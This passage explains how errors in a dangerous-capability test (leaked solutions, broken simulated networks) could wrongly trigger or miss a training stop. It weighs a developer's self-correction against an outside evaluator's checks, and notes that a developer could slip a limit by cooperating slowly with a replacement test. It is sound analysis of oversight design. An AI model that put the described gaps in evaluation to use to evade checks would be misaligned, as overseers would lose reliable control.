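A faulty test could also trigger the limit by mistake. Suppose the developer's model breaks into 55 of the 100 networks, but the solutions to 12 of those 55 had leaked into its training data. Without those 12, its score is 43 out of 88, or 49 per cent, so the limit doesn't apply. Under the bare promise, the developer would find this error and resume training, and outsiders would have to trust its correction. Under the second version, the evaluator would check the correction and publish the reasons before training resumed.

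An error that makes the score too low matters more than one that makes it too high. Suppose a model scores 46 out of 100, but ten of the simulated networks were broken, so no model could have solved them. Its real score is 46 out of 90, or 51 per cent, and training should stop. A developer relying on its own test has little reason to look for this error. The second version helps here too, if the evaluator checks for errors in both directions whatever the score.

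The second version fails if the test itself turns out to be a poor guide to danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside test conditions. If a model passes easily in a simulation but fails against real defenders, or the reverse, correcting the score won't help. Someone has to design a new test while the developer waits to resume training, and the choice of test may decide whether the developer can resume. If the evaluator has no deadline, the developer could wait for months because of a limit that nobody can justify. If training resumes automatically after a deadline, the developer could lift its own limit by cooperating slowly with the new test.
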